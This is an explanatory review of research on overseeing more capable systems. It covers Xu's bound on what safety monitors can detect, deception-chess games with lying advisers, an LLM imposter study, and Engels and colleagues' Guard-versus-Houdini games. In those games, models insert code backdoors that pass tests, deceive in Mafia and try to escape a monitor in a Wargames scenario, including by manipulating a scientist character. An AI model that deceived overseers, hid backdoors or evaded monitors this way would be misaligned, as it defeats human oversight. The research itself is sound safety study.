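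*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against these attacks: training KataGo on positions from the attacks, training it over several rounds against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. This suggests that weak evaluators can keep finding flaws in a stronger system, but that those flaws are hard to fix. The adversaries had an advantage that most evaluators lack, however, since they could play as many games as they needed and the rules of Go settled who had won each one.

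Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* centers on the advantage of judging a system by results that evaluators can check without matching its skill. In 1970, grandmasters could have assessed a chess program by grading its moves. This would have worked for decades but started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves they preferred weren't always the ones that won. We can still rank today's engines because they play each other, and counting wins takes no skill at chess.

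Manheim worries that most domains have no equivalent of wins and losses to count. Suppose an AI system correctly reports cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see any. If radiologists' labels serve as the answer key, the report is marked as an error. Someone could check whether the patient had visible cancer a year later, but only if they thought to look. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors would reject one that seemed wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

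Ranking engines by results also provides less information than an evaluator usually needs. It can show that one engine is 200 points stronger than another without showing which moves were mistakes.

### When the evidence can't show the flaw

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the assistant agrees. An honest assistant would agree, but so would a sycophantic one that agrees with whatever the user believes, so nobody can tell from this exchange which kind it is. An evaluator would have to rerun the conversation with a user who believes the capital is Sydney and compare the replies.

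In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) calculates the most that any evaluator could detect from a given kind of evidence. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of what an evaluator sees when the work is sound, and *P*₁ the distribution when it is flawed. The *total variation distance* (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of observations. It ranges from 0, when every observation is equally likely from sound and flawed work, to 1, when the two never produce the same observation.

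For example, suppose an evaluator sees only a program's test report, and past experience gives these invented frequencies:

| Test report | Sound programs | Flawed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 30% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Alarming | 10% | 40% |

The largest difference is for clean reports, at 60% against 30%, so TV is 0.3. (Adding mixed reports to the set gives 90% against 60%, which is the same difference.)

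Any evaluator's policy amounts to a set *A* of observations that they accept. They accept a share *P*₀(*A*) of the sound work and reject a share 1 − *P*₁(*A*) of the flawed work, so:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P_0(A) - P_1(A)}{2} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

The inequality holds because TV is, by definition, the largest value that *P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*) can take. Deciding at random some of the time doesn't help, because it only averages the results of several policies. In the example, an evaluator who accepts only clean reports reaches the limit of 65% by accepting 60% of sound programs and rejecting 70% of flawed ones. More skill can't help an evaluator exceed this limit using the same reports, but even a less skilled evaluator might exceed it by running the program.

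The bound doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill. When TV is 0, no evaluator can do better than 50%. The strong form of the skill-gap claim also predicts 50% beyond some gap, so researchers who find detection at chance have to show that the evidence was sufficient before they attribute the result to the gap. In chess, the position on the board settles whether a move is a mistake, so TV is 1 and insufficient evidence can't explain the club player's failures.

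To separate the other causes, Xu considers the best policy available to an evaluator with limited knowledge. Let TV<sub>H</sub> be the largest difference that any such policy can achieve. Writing BA for balanced accuracy, the evaluator's shortfall from a perfect score then has three parts:

$$1 - \text{BA} = \underbrace{\frac{1 - \text{TV}}{2}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\frac{\text{TV} - \text{TV}_H}{2}}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\frac{1 + \text{TV}_H}{2} - \text{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

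The irreducible loss comes from the limits of the evidence. The knowledge loss comes from distinctions the evaluator doesn't know enough to draw, and the utilisation loss comes from not fully using what they do know. If TV is 0.8, TV<sub>H</sub> is 0.5 and the evaluator scores 60%, these losses are 10, 15 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Training the evaluator could reduce the knowledge and utilisation losses, but not the irreducible loss.

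### When capable evaluators don't use the evidence

Xu used this to test nine language models as safety monitors. Each model read short exchanges in which an assistant gave a user a personal detail, and decided whether the detail had come from another customer's data. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. All were well behind the best models of late 2026. Xu built the cases so that TV was known exactly.

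With TV at 0, the models scored about 50%, which was the best possible score. With TV at 1, the wrong details were plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked for this scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

More capable models weren't detectably better. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15 (*p* = 0.71). With only nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the stronger models.

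Changing the instructions gave better evidence that ability wasn't the main problem. Xu added a rule telling the monitors to check whether the detail was of the right kind for the request. Among the seven models tested both ways, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. With TV at 0, the same rule made no real difference, as the bound requires. The models could evidently do most of the check but hadn't been doing it, and human reviewers of AI work also sometimes run the wrong checks. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points but says a lack of capability may account for some of them.

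A further experiment used cases in which the single exchange contained no usable evidence. Xu varied what else the monitors received and whether they had an explicit rule for comparing it with the reply:

| Evidence given to the monitor | No comparison rule | With comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The exchange and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The exchange and the correct detail | 68.2% | 100% |

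In the top right cell, the monitors had to imagine the second run because they didn't have one. Their guesses matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. More reasoning about the exchange couldn't replace running it again. The second run was also far less useful to monitors that didn't have a rule for comparing the two runs.

The remedy was less dependable when Xu tried it on sycophancy. Monitors with a second run and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o scored 89% with the rule and 99% without it. An organisation would have to test such a procedure separately for each model and each kind of flaw.

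Xu's benchmark had a flaw that capable evaluators missed. In an early version, Xu wrote the pairs of details by hand, and two frontier models judged all 40 sets of cases sound. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the other customer's detail was the larger, higher or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without considering whose data it was. A two-line statistical test revealed the pattern, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

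## Chess players advised by stronger players who may be lying

In 2020, Miller and colleagues proposed an experiment similar to the case of the club player with two conflicting advisers, but with only one adviser, a much stronger chess program that they call an oracle. A random draw at the start decides whether the oracle's advice is meant to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result, and the odds are bad enough that following every suggestion would be worse than ignoring all the advice. The open question is whether the player can still benefit from it.

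The plan was to train programs for all the roles first and bring in human players later. The main result would be the probability of the oracle being friendly below which the player ignores it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. To check that the player is using the advice, the experimenters could make it choose a move before hearing from the oracle, then let it play only that move or one the oracle suggests.

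Experiments that test whether players can judge a stronger player's advice would have to leave out positions where even a suspicious player should obey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying a friendly adviser wins 95% of games and obeying a hostile one wins 5%. A player who would win half the time alone should obey only if the adviser is more likely to be friendly than hostile. A player who would win 10% of the time alone should obey if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above about 6%. The second player has so little to lose by obeying that they don't need to judge the advice.

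### What it takes to earn trust

A hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can, so a friendly oracle has to earn trust by doing something a hostile one wouldn't. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player opens two doors in turn, and an oracle suggests which door to open each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle suggests the door with the great prize first. A hostile oracle never would, because it could then use the player's trust only to keep them from the small prize. A player who finds the great prize behind the first door can therefore trust the second suggestion.

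One of the other doors now has a trap behind it. The trap works only if the player opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will therefore give away the great prize to win the player's trust for the second choice, so good advice on the first door doesn't prove that the oracle is honest.

Chess is more like the game with the trap, because one bad move can undo thirty good ones. A lying adviser still risks giving so much good advice that the player wins anyway, and something like this happened when people tried the experiment.

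### Why an honest adviser may avoid the best move

Miller and colleagues worried that a player would reject the best move because it looked strange. Even a player who accepts the move may not know what to do next. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem using games in which two chess programs shared each side and a coin toss before every move decided which of them played it. The weaker partner was Maia, which imitates human players rated about 1100 on the website Lichess. The stronger partner was either Leela, a superhuman program, or one of three programs built to allow for Maia's mistakes.

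The best of the three scored about 66% against the team with Leela, but 14% when it played alone against Leela. Being weaker wasn't enough to make a good partner, because Maia did badly when it also filled the stronger partner's role. Human experts adjust to weaker partners too. In a variant called hand and brain, the stronger partner names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that he often picks inferior moves because they suit his partner.

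Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how hard a program's best line is to follow. Let Δ be the advantage of the best move over the second best, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and let Δ₀ be the smallest difference a player can reliably see. The chance of choosing the better of the two is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. In a line of four moves by each side, where the best move is always 50 centipawns better than the next, a beginner would find each move 62% of the time and the whole line about 2% of the time. An expert would find the whole line about 95% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, because the Δ₀ values are rough estimates from earlier data and nobody tested players on these lines. Still, a beginner has to take most of such a line on trust,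 whether or not the adviser is honest.

An honest adviser can offer a simpler, weaker move instead, but then the advice looks more like a liar's. Chris Land, a FIDE Master, suggested that a liar could recommend a weak move by comparing it with even weaker ones and never mentioning the strong one. When Land asks students which of three moves is best, they compare the three carefully and miss a fourth that gives checkmate at once. Land also expected that, against a reasonably strong opponent, almost any human advice would look deceptive.

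### Zane's design and the first game

In October 2023 Zane, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, set out to run a version with human advisers, following a suggestion by Yudkowsky. *Deception Chess* (2023) reports the first game. Player A faces a stronger opponent, B, and takes advice from three players, called C, who are stronger than B. One adviser is honest and the other two want A to lose. A doesn't know which one is honest, but the advisers can explain their moves and argue with each other. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people could get AI systems to do alignment research for them even if they couldn't trust what the systems told them.

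Several readers suggested that whenever the advisers disagree, they could play the position out against each other, since a liar could win those games only by playing well. Zane ruled this out because nobody can test an AI alignment plan in a distant galaxy before using it on Earth. One reader replied that playing positions out is hard to forbid, since advisers who answer each other's moves with counter-moves are already playing out part of the game.

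In the first game, A was Alex, who played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation (USCF) scale. The advisers played at roughly 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the liars. The opponent was Komodo 12, a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 should score about 9% of the points against one rated 1250.

Alex won the game. The liars gave good advice at first, partly because they knew the opening better than Zane did. Adam then persuaded Alex to make the first big mistake, a pawn advance on move 17. The others put up little resistance, and Zane hadn't noticed the opponent's best reply.

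On move 21 the advisers discussed an active queen move that Zane supported. Aphyer, who was lying to Alex, also thought it was clearly best and so argued against it, saying that the queen might get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help the opponent. Alex believed this and chose a quieter move. A chess program later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's invented warning had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. Later, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but everyone found that too suspicious to follow.

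Adam dropped out near the end and admitted to lying, which left two candidates for the honest adviser. Alex thought there was a 70% chance it was Aphyer. Aphyer had planned to build trust with mostly honest advice and betray Alex later, but the opponent gave away pawns and their position collapsed before Aphyer did so.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. The advisers often suggested moves that Alex recognised as good but wouldn't have considered, and Alex found moves much easier to evaluate than to come up with. This partly supports Christiano's view that checking is easier than producing. But the liars mostly gave good advice, and on move 21 Alex made the right choice for a reason that a liar had made up. Alex didn't expect the result to hold with a much larger skill gap.

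### The second game

Max, who took the advice in the second game, was new to chess. The advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and the opponent was a weaker version of Komodo. Max sometimes got the notation wrong, and on move 15 he moved a different pawn from the one the advisers suggested.

The advisers could rarely discuss lines more than a move or two long, so they argued about general strategy. Conor, the honest adviser, found it harder to justify his suggestions in those terms. On move 22, Blake, one of the dishonest advisers, told Max to capture a rook with his knight. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. The opponent took his queen on the next move, and checkmate followed on move 34.

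| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player taking advice | about 800–900 USCF | newcomer |
| Advisers | about 1500–1600 USCF | about 1900 Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 USCF | Komodo 10, officially 1400 Chess.com |
| Result | win | loss |
| Player's final view of the advisers | 70% on a liar being honest | identified both liars |

Max was sure afterwards that Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he correctly picked the other one with 90% confidence. Max therefore lost despite judging the advisers correctly, while the player who misjudged them won. Knowing who is honest is evidently a different skill from choosing good moves, though Max may have become sure about Blake only after losing his queen.

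The losing capture is also a poor example of a flaw that the evaluator lacked the skill to detect. The refutation was one move long, and even a beginner can see that the opponent's queen can take Max's. Max's inexperience and lack of time seem to explain the mistake better than the liars' skill at chess does.

### Are confusion and time pressure part of the test?

Zane described the short time limit and the trouble with notation as confounders, outside factors that obscure the result. One reader objected that they were part of what the experiment should measure, because people who take advice from AI systems on hard problems will also be confused and short of time. A good adviser should notice this and respond, for instance by stopping to explain the notation. If an honest adviser avoids suggesting a pause for fear of looking suspicious, that is also a useful finding.

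Another reader answered that a novice who keeps getting the notation wrong would lose even with three honest advisers, and that nobody would ask a grandmother who has never written code to do a difficult programming job with AI advice. The first reader thought that today's researchers might understand the alignment of superhuman systems about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Zane thought the confusion about the rules was unrealistic, because people working on alignment know what they are trying to achieve. Zane conceded, though, that "confounder" was probably the wrong word for the time limit.

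They were partly arguing about different questions. Counting every cause of failure, including notation, makes sense for finding out whether novices do well with advisers they can't trust, but not for finding out whether a skill gap stops them from detecting lies. A volunteer had suggested a control that would help with both questions, in which the same player also plays games with three honest advisers. If Max lost those games too, the liars couldn't be the main cause. Neither game had such a control.

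### How much two games can show

One win in two games is compatible with almost any chance of winning. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%, and that assumes both games used the same set-up, when the player, the advisers and the opponent all changed. Max was weaker than Alex and the skill gap was probably larger, so either difference could explain his loss equally well. Zane wondered whether the effect of good advice would vanish between beginners and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, but two games can't answer that either.

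The games are more useful as examples of what can happen. A liar who has to sound honest may give a lot of good advice, and a player can benefit without knowing whom to trust. Zane warned against relying on this with AI systems, which would be less likely to accidentally help a player by misreading the position and might have many more chances to deceive.

Getting a reliable estimate would take many games. If advice raised a player's chance of winning from 9% to 50%, an experimenter would need about 20 games with advice and 20 without to have a good chance of detecting it. At two and a half hours each, the advised games alone would take the player and three advisers a combined total of about 200 hours. A reader of *Deception Chess* suggested giving all five roles to language models with access to chess programs of different strengths. The advisers would need to give convincing reasons as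 well as good moves, and researchers are now working on models that can do both. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) evaluates a model on whether its recommended moves are good, whether it supports them by analysing the alternatives, and whether its explanations are coherent.

### Willis's test positions

In a full game, the player can learn whom to trust by seeing how earlier suggestions turned out. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, removed that feedback by asking readers to judge single positions, and wrote the arguments for both the honest adviser and the deceptive one.

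In the first position, the advisers disagreed about whether Black should exchange queens. Of five readers who answered, three chose the exchange, which was the weaker move. One of them was rated 2100 USCF, well above Willis, so a skill gap can't explain that reader's mistake. Willis acknowledged that the position was a poor test because both moves left Black better off. One reader who leaned towards the right move had guessed that Willis found it with a computer, because that move looked less natural than the other.

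The second position had a clearer answer. A quiet pawn move kept White about two pawns ahead, and a more aggressive one left White about two pawns behind. Readers could question both advisers. One reader, who estimated their own strength at about 1450 on Chess.com, questioned them at length and even pretended to prefer a different move to see how they would react. This reader ended up 75% confident in the liar. They had asked about two of Black's replies to the aggressive move, but never about the one that refuted it. The liar had said that reply would lose material for Black. Even after checking with a chess program, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning in the position six moves later.

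A reader rated about 1400 leaned towards the honest adviser in both positions because they distrusted advisers who ignored obvious replies by the opponent. But Willis had left out at least one of those replies only to save space, and random guessing would get both positions right a quarter of the time.

### Honest advisers of unknown quality

Even sincere advice can be wrong. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) studied 102 tournament players in Lebanon who received sincere advice from a strong or a weak player. The players judged 20 positions by choosing one of four evaluations, from a large advantage for Black to a large advantage for White. They then saw an adviser's answers, without explanations, and could change their own. One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, who got 75% right. The other was a casual player who got 15% right,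 worse than guessing.

The researchers split the players into a stronger and a weaker half:

| Correct answers | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 41.8% | 31.2% |
| After the casual player's advice | 38.4% | 26.1% |
| After the master's advice | 50.8% | 42.5% |

Anyone who always copied the master would have scored 75%. Yet players who knew the advice came from the master still kept their own answer about half the time when the two differed. Other players knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. Always copying the unknown adviser would have scored 45% on average, more than either the weaker or the stronger half of players scored alone. But when the advice differed from their own answer, the weaker half kept their answer 64% of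 the time and the stronger half 80%.

These players lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In Zane's games, a player who distrusted everyone could have looked prudent while rejecting good advice. The study doesn't show how the players would have done with explanations, which might have helped them recognise the master or helped a liar mislead them.

### An imposter with no advantage in skill

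The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), used language models in place of people. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move and voted on it, choosing from four candidates of different quality offered by the chess program Stockfish. In some games, one copy was an imposter that argued for a weak move but not the worst one. The researchers improved the imposter's strategies over many rounds, keeping those that did the most damage and escaped detection.

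The table gives the median final position over 20 games, in centipawns from the team's point of view:

| Fourth member of the team | No warning | Warned of a possible imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and capable | +198 | +46.5 |
| Honest but weak at chess | +91 | +64 |
| Imposter, early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| Imposter, improved strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

A weak but honest member did much less harm than an imposter. Warning the team did harm when there was no imposter, because honest agents began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves. The warning helped a lot when an imposter was present, though Le Mercier and colleagues advise against such warnings. If we treat the medians as averages, which is only a rough approximation, a warning is worth giving when the chance of an imposter is above about 26%, and in Zane's games that chance was 100%.

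The imposter had no advantage in skill over the other agents. Even so, after reading complete discussions, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 61% of the imposters, and about 30% of the agents it accused of lying were honest. Its main mistake was to treat any agent that argued sincerely for a plausible move as honest.

The researchers trained a much smaller model on labelled examples of earlier imposters. It watched from outside and silently removed any agent it flagged. Against the improved strategies, which it had never seen, it removed the imposter in 89% of games and an honest agent in only one of the 20. The team's median result rose from −284.5 to +262. Practice at recognising imposters seems to have mattered more here than matching their skill at chess.

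## Oversight games between language models

The chess experiments covered only a few skill gaps, with different players each time. Engels and colleagues used language models to cover many more. They had 14 models play four games in nearly every pairing, with each model playing both the overseer and the system trying to get past the overseer. From the results, they estimated how much each side benefits from general ability. They then calculated whether a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, could oversee a system too strong for the first model to oversee alone.

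### Two ratings for each model

In every game, the overseer is called the *Guard* and the system trying to evade it is called the *Houdini*, after the escape artist. The same model can play either role. One side wins each game. The win-rate matrix is a square table of the results, with 196 entries for 14 models. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of games that model *i* won as Guard against model *j* as Houdini.

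Engels and colleagues summarise each model's performance with two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini, the role that tries to escape. They choose the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The Elo formula gives a Guard's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and the Houdini's. Suppose a model wins 76% of its games as Guard against an average Houdini, but only 36% as Houdini against an average Guard. Its Guard rating is then about 200 points above the average Houdini's rating, and its Houdini rating is about 100 points below the average Guard's. The study needs to measure this difference between roles, which a single rating would hide.

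Like any Elo ratings, these assume that the players can be put in order, which wasn't true of KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs.

### From general ability to skill at the game

Engels and colleagues then relate each model's two ratings to its general ability. They measure general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena scores are also on an Elo scale. The 14 models ranged from 1103, for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, to 1377, for a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o current in early 2025.

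They expected the relation to have three parts. A model with too little general ability can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above some threshold, extra ability makes it a better player. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and more ability stops helping. If *g* is general ability, the model's rating at the game is

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

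Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the heights of the two plateaus, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the points where the slope begins and ends, and α is its steepness. If α is 1.5 and the slope runs from 1100 to 1300, two models with general scores of 1150 and 1250 are 150 points apart at the game. Two models with general scores of 1350 and 1450 score equally at the game, although they are also 100 points apart in general ability.

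Engels and colleagues first tested this curve on a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. These numbers are five apart, so the opponent can never reach the next one in a single turn, but the first player can always reach it on the following turn. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the researchers ran the programs against one another.

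As expected, ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Among the strongest models, ratings remained higher in one role than in the other, because greater ability can't cancel the advantage of going first. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because votes in Chatbot Arena partly reflect people's tastes rather than a model's intelligence.

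The full curve has four adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 14 models. In the other games the researchers therefore compared it with a straight line and with curves that have only one plateau. They used a standard criterion, the Akaike Information Criterion, which penalises each additional parameter:

$$\text{AIC} = 2\,(k - \ln L)$$

In this formula, *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is how likely the data are under the best fit. Lower scores are better, so an extra plateau is worth including only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

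### Mafia and Debate

Mafia is a party game, played here with five villagers and one Mafia member whose identity the villagers don't know. At night the Mafia member removes a villager, and during the day the remaining players talk and then vote someone out. The villagers are the Guards, and they win by voting out the Mafia member. The Mafia member is the Houdini and wins when only one villager is left.

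Models with more general ability played both roles better, but villager play improved faster with ability than Mafia play did. Engels and colleagues conclude that in this game general ability helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. One transcript shows why detection is difficult. A villager describes how she would behave as the Mafia member, then realises that she is already behaving that way. The hostile chess oracle created the same problem, since it could say anything a friendly one could.

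In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model reads the transcript and picks a winner. The judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. The main results use TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. More capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because a more persuasive liar also faces a more persuasive opponent.

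The results were similar for questions about stories and for logic puzzles. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference on either side. Each set had only 20 questions, so a judge who is right half the time could easily score from 30% to 70% against one debating model. Fitting a line through many pairings reduces that noise, but all the pairings in a set used the same 20 questions, and a different 20 might have given a different slope.

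Kenton and colleagues, whose debate format Engels and colleagues followed, found that stronger debaters modestly improved the judge's accuracy. In the games' terms, that would make the Houdinis' line slope downwards. Both results are encouraging for oversight, but neither shows that a judge can tell when a debater is wrong about something the judge can't follow.

### Backdoor Code and Wargames

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gets a working program and tries to change it so that the program gives a wrong result on one rare input but still passes its normal tests. The Guard reads the program and judges five separate times whether someone has tampered with it, and the majority judgment counts. If the Houdini fails to produce a working change in five attempts, the Guard wins automatically.

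This was the only game in which performance rose more steeply with ability for Houdinis than for Guards. Guards did well against the models in the study because their performance started higher, but it barely improved with ability. Engels and colleagues call this pattern concerning because attackers gain more from greater ability than overseers do.

However, the slope does not show that stronger Houdinis make backdoors that are harder to detect. They were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past a Guard. For example, suppose a weak Houdini makes a working backdoor 20% of the time and a strong one 60% of the time, and the Guard misses half of the working backdoors from either. The weak Houdini wins 10% of its games and the strong one 30%, so the strong one gets a higher rating even though its backdoors are no harder to detect.

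In this game, the system's ability had no visible effect on the share of flaws the evaluator missed, which is evidence against the gap explanation. The evidence is limited because the flaws were simple. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors are often obvious to humans, whereas real attacks can be spread over several files. The nearly flat line for Guards resembles Xu's result for safety monitors, whose misses also had no detectable relation to their ability.

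Wargames is a role-playing exercise about a fictional company that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The Houdini plays the company's AI system, which is trying to escape, and the Guard plays a monitoring system that is trying to stop it. Each month both sides submit five actions to a narrator, always played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The narrator decides what happens and gives each side only the information it would have. After five months the narrator judges whether the system has escaped.

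The Guard's rating rose with general ability, while the Houdini's rose little if at all. Engels and colleagues tried limiting the number of actions and making the narrator stricter, so that a clever escape plan would count for more, but the results barely changed. Models of different ability used roughly similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones didn't escape more often.

The narrator's fixed ability may be another reason, because the narrator has to judge whether a plan would work. If a strong model has an excellent plan that the narrator can't follow, the narrator may treat it like an ordinary one, and the model would gain nothing from its extra skill. The transcripts also suggest a limited imagination. In 12% of them, the system tries to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a character from a chatbot website.

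Engels and colleagues make two recommendations for designing oversight, based on the four games. The overseer should start with an advantage over a system of equal general ability, and it should gain more from each improvement in ability than the system does. If it gains more, a given gap in general ability hurts the overseer less when both models are stronger.

### Conflicting results from other deception games

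In Mafia, better models gained more at detection than at deception, but experiments with similar games give reason to doubt that this always happens. In Among Us, two impostors try to kill off five crewmates, who can vote to remove anyone they suspect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of it with 18 models and rated deception and detection separately. The models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, were much better than the others at deceiving but about the same at detecting.

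In another 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3, the larger model, did better as an impostor, and Phi-4, the smaller one, did better as a crewmate. With only two models, the result could be peculiar to Phi-4, but it shows that the model that is better at deceiving isn't always better at detecting deception.

The disagreement with Mafia has at least two possible explanations. First, crewmates in Among Us can also win by finishing a list of tasks, so their ratings don't measure detection alone. Second, none of the 14 models Engels and colleagues tested were reasoning models. If reasoning training improves deception more than detection, the slopes they measured in early 2025 would be too optimistic for newer systems.

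A larger study with newer models shows that the rules also matter. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a version of Mafia with special roles. The two best models played well as both werewolves and villagers.

While the game was being designed, Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats under several sets of rules. The village team won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, but 56.7% after changes to the speaking order, the handling of tied votes and the powers of one special role. This is a shift of about 130 Elo points with no change in any player's skill. The Guards' head start therefore depends on the rules of the game, and it is hard to say which rules would best represent the oversight of a real system.

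### Chains of trusted overseers

A developer who trusts one model may need to oversee another that is much stronger. In *nested scalable oversight*, the trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the developer trusts the second model too and uses it to oversee a third, and so on until the chain reaches the strongest system. One failure is enough to put an untrusted model in charge of the next step. The chain therefore works only if every step does, and if the steps are independent its chance of success is the product of theirs:

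$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

To find each of these chances, let *D* be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let *T* be the gap between their game ratings. Suppose the chain has *n* equal steps, so each Houdini is *D*/*n* points above its Guard in general ability. Suppose both slopes are 1, so each point of general ability adds one point to a player's game rating in either role.

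Set the first Guard's rating at the game to 0. At step *k*, the Guard is *k* − 1 steps above the first one, so its rating is (*k* − 1)*D*/*n*. The Houdini it faces is *n* − *k* steps below the final one, so its rating is *T* − (*n* − *k*)*D*/*n*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the Houdini's lead:

$$T - \frac{(n-1)D}{n} = T - D + \frac{D}{n}$$

The step number *k* has dropped out, so every step is equally hard. Putting this lead into the Elo formula and multiplying the *n* equal chances gives

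$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(T - D + D/n)/400}}\right)^n$$

One of the cases that Engels and colleagues illustrate has a general gap of 500 and a gap at the game of 300:

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 points | 61% | 14% |
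| 10 | −150 points | 70% | 3% |

Going from one step to two nearly triples the chance of success at each step, so the overall chance rises even though both steps must succeed. Adding a third step raises the chance per step only from 43% to 55%, so the overall chance falls because all three must succeed.

Smaller steps help less and less because there is a limit to how easy a step can become. If the steps were tiny, each Guard would face a Houdini of almost equal general ability. In this example, a Guard is 200 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal general ability, since *D* − *T* is 200. A player with a 200-point lead wins 76% of the time, so the chance of success per step cannot exceed 76%. Once the steps are small, each additional step therefore cuts the overall chance of success by about a quarter or more, while barely making the other steps easier.

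How useful a chain can be therefore depends on the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. With a lead of 1,000 points and a general gap of 1,500, one step succeeds about 5% of the time and a chain of nine succeeds about 93% of the time. With no lead, a chain only makes things worse. For example, if both gaps are 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps 5.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case, and also when the game strongly favours the Houdini. When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches

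$$n^* = \frac{D \ln 10}{400}$$

For a general gap of 1,500 this is about 8.6, so extra steps eventually stop helping even in a very favourable game.

Under the formula, if the general gap in the example grows from 500 to 800 while the gap at the game stays at 300, the best chain's chance of success rises from 18% to 52%. The system has gained 300 points of general ability but is no better at the game. With the slope still at 1, this means that Houdinis at every level of general ability are 300 points worse at the game than in the original example, so the early steps are easier. The rise therefore doesn't show that a system becomes easier to oversee as it becomes more capable.

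### Success at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then applied the method to the lines they had fitted to their four games, using the best number of steps in each. These are the estimates for a final system 400 Arena points above the first Guard:

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
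| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

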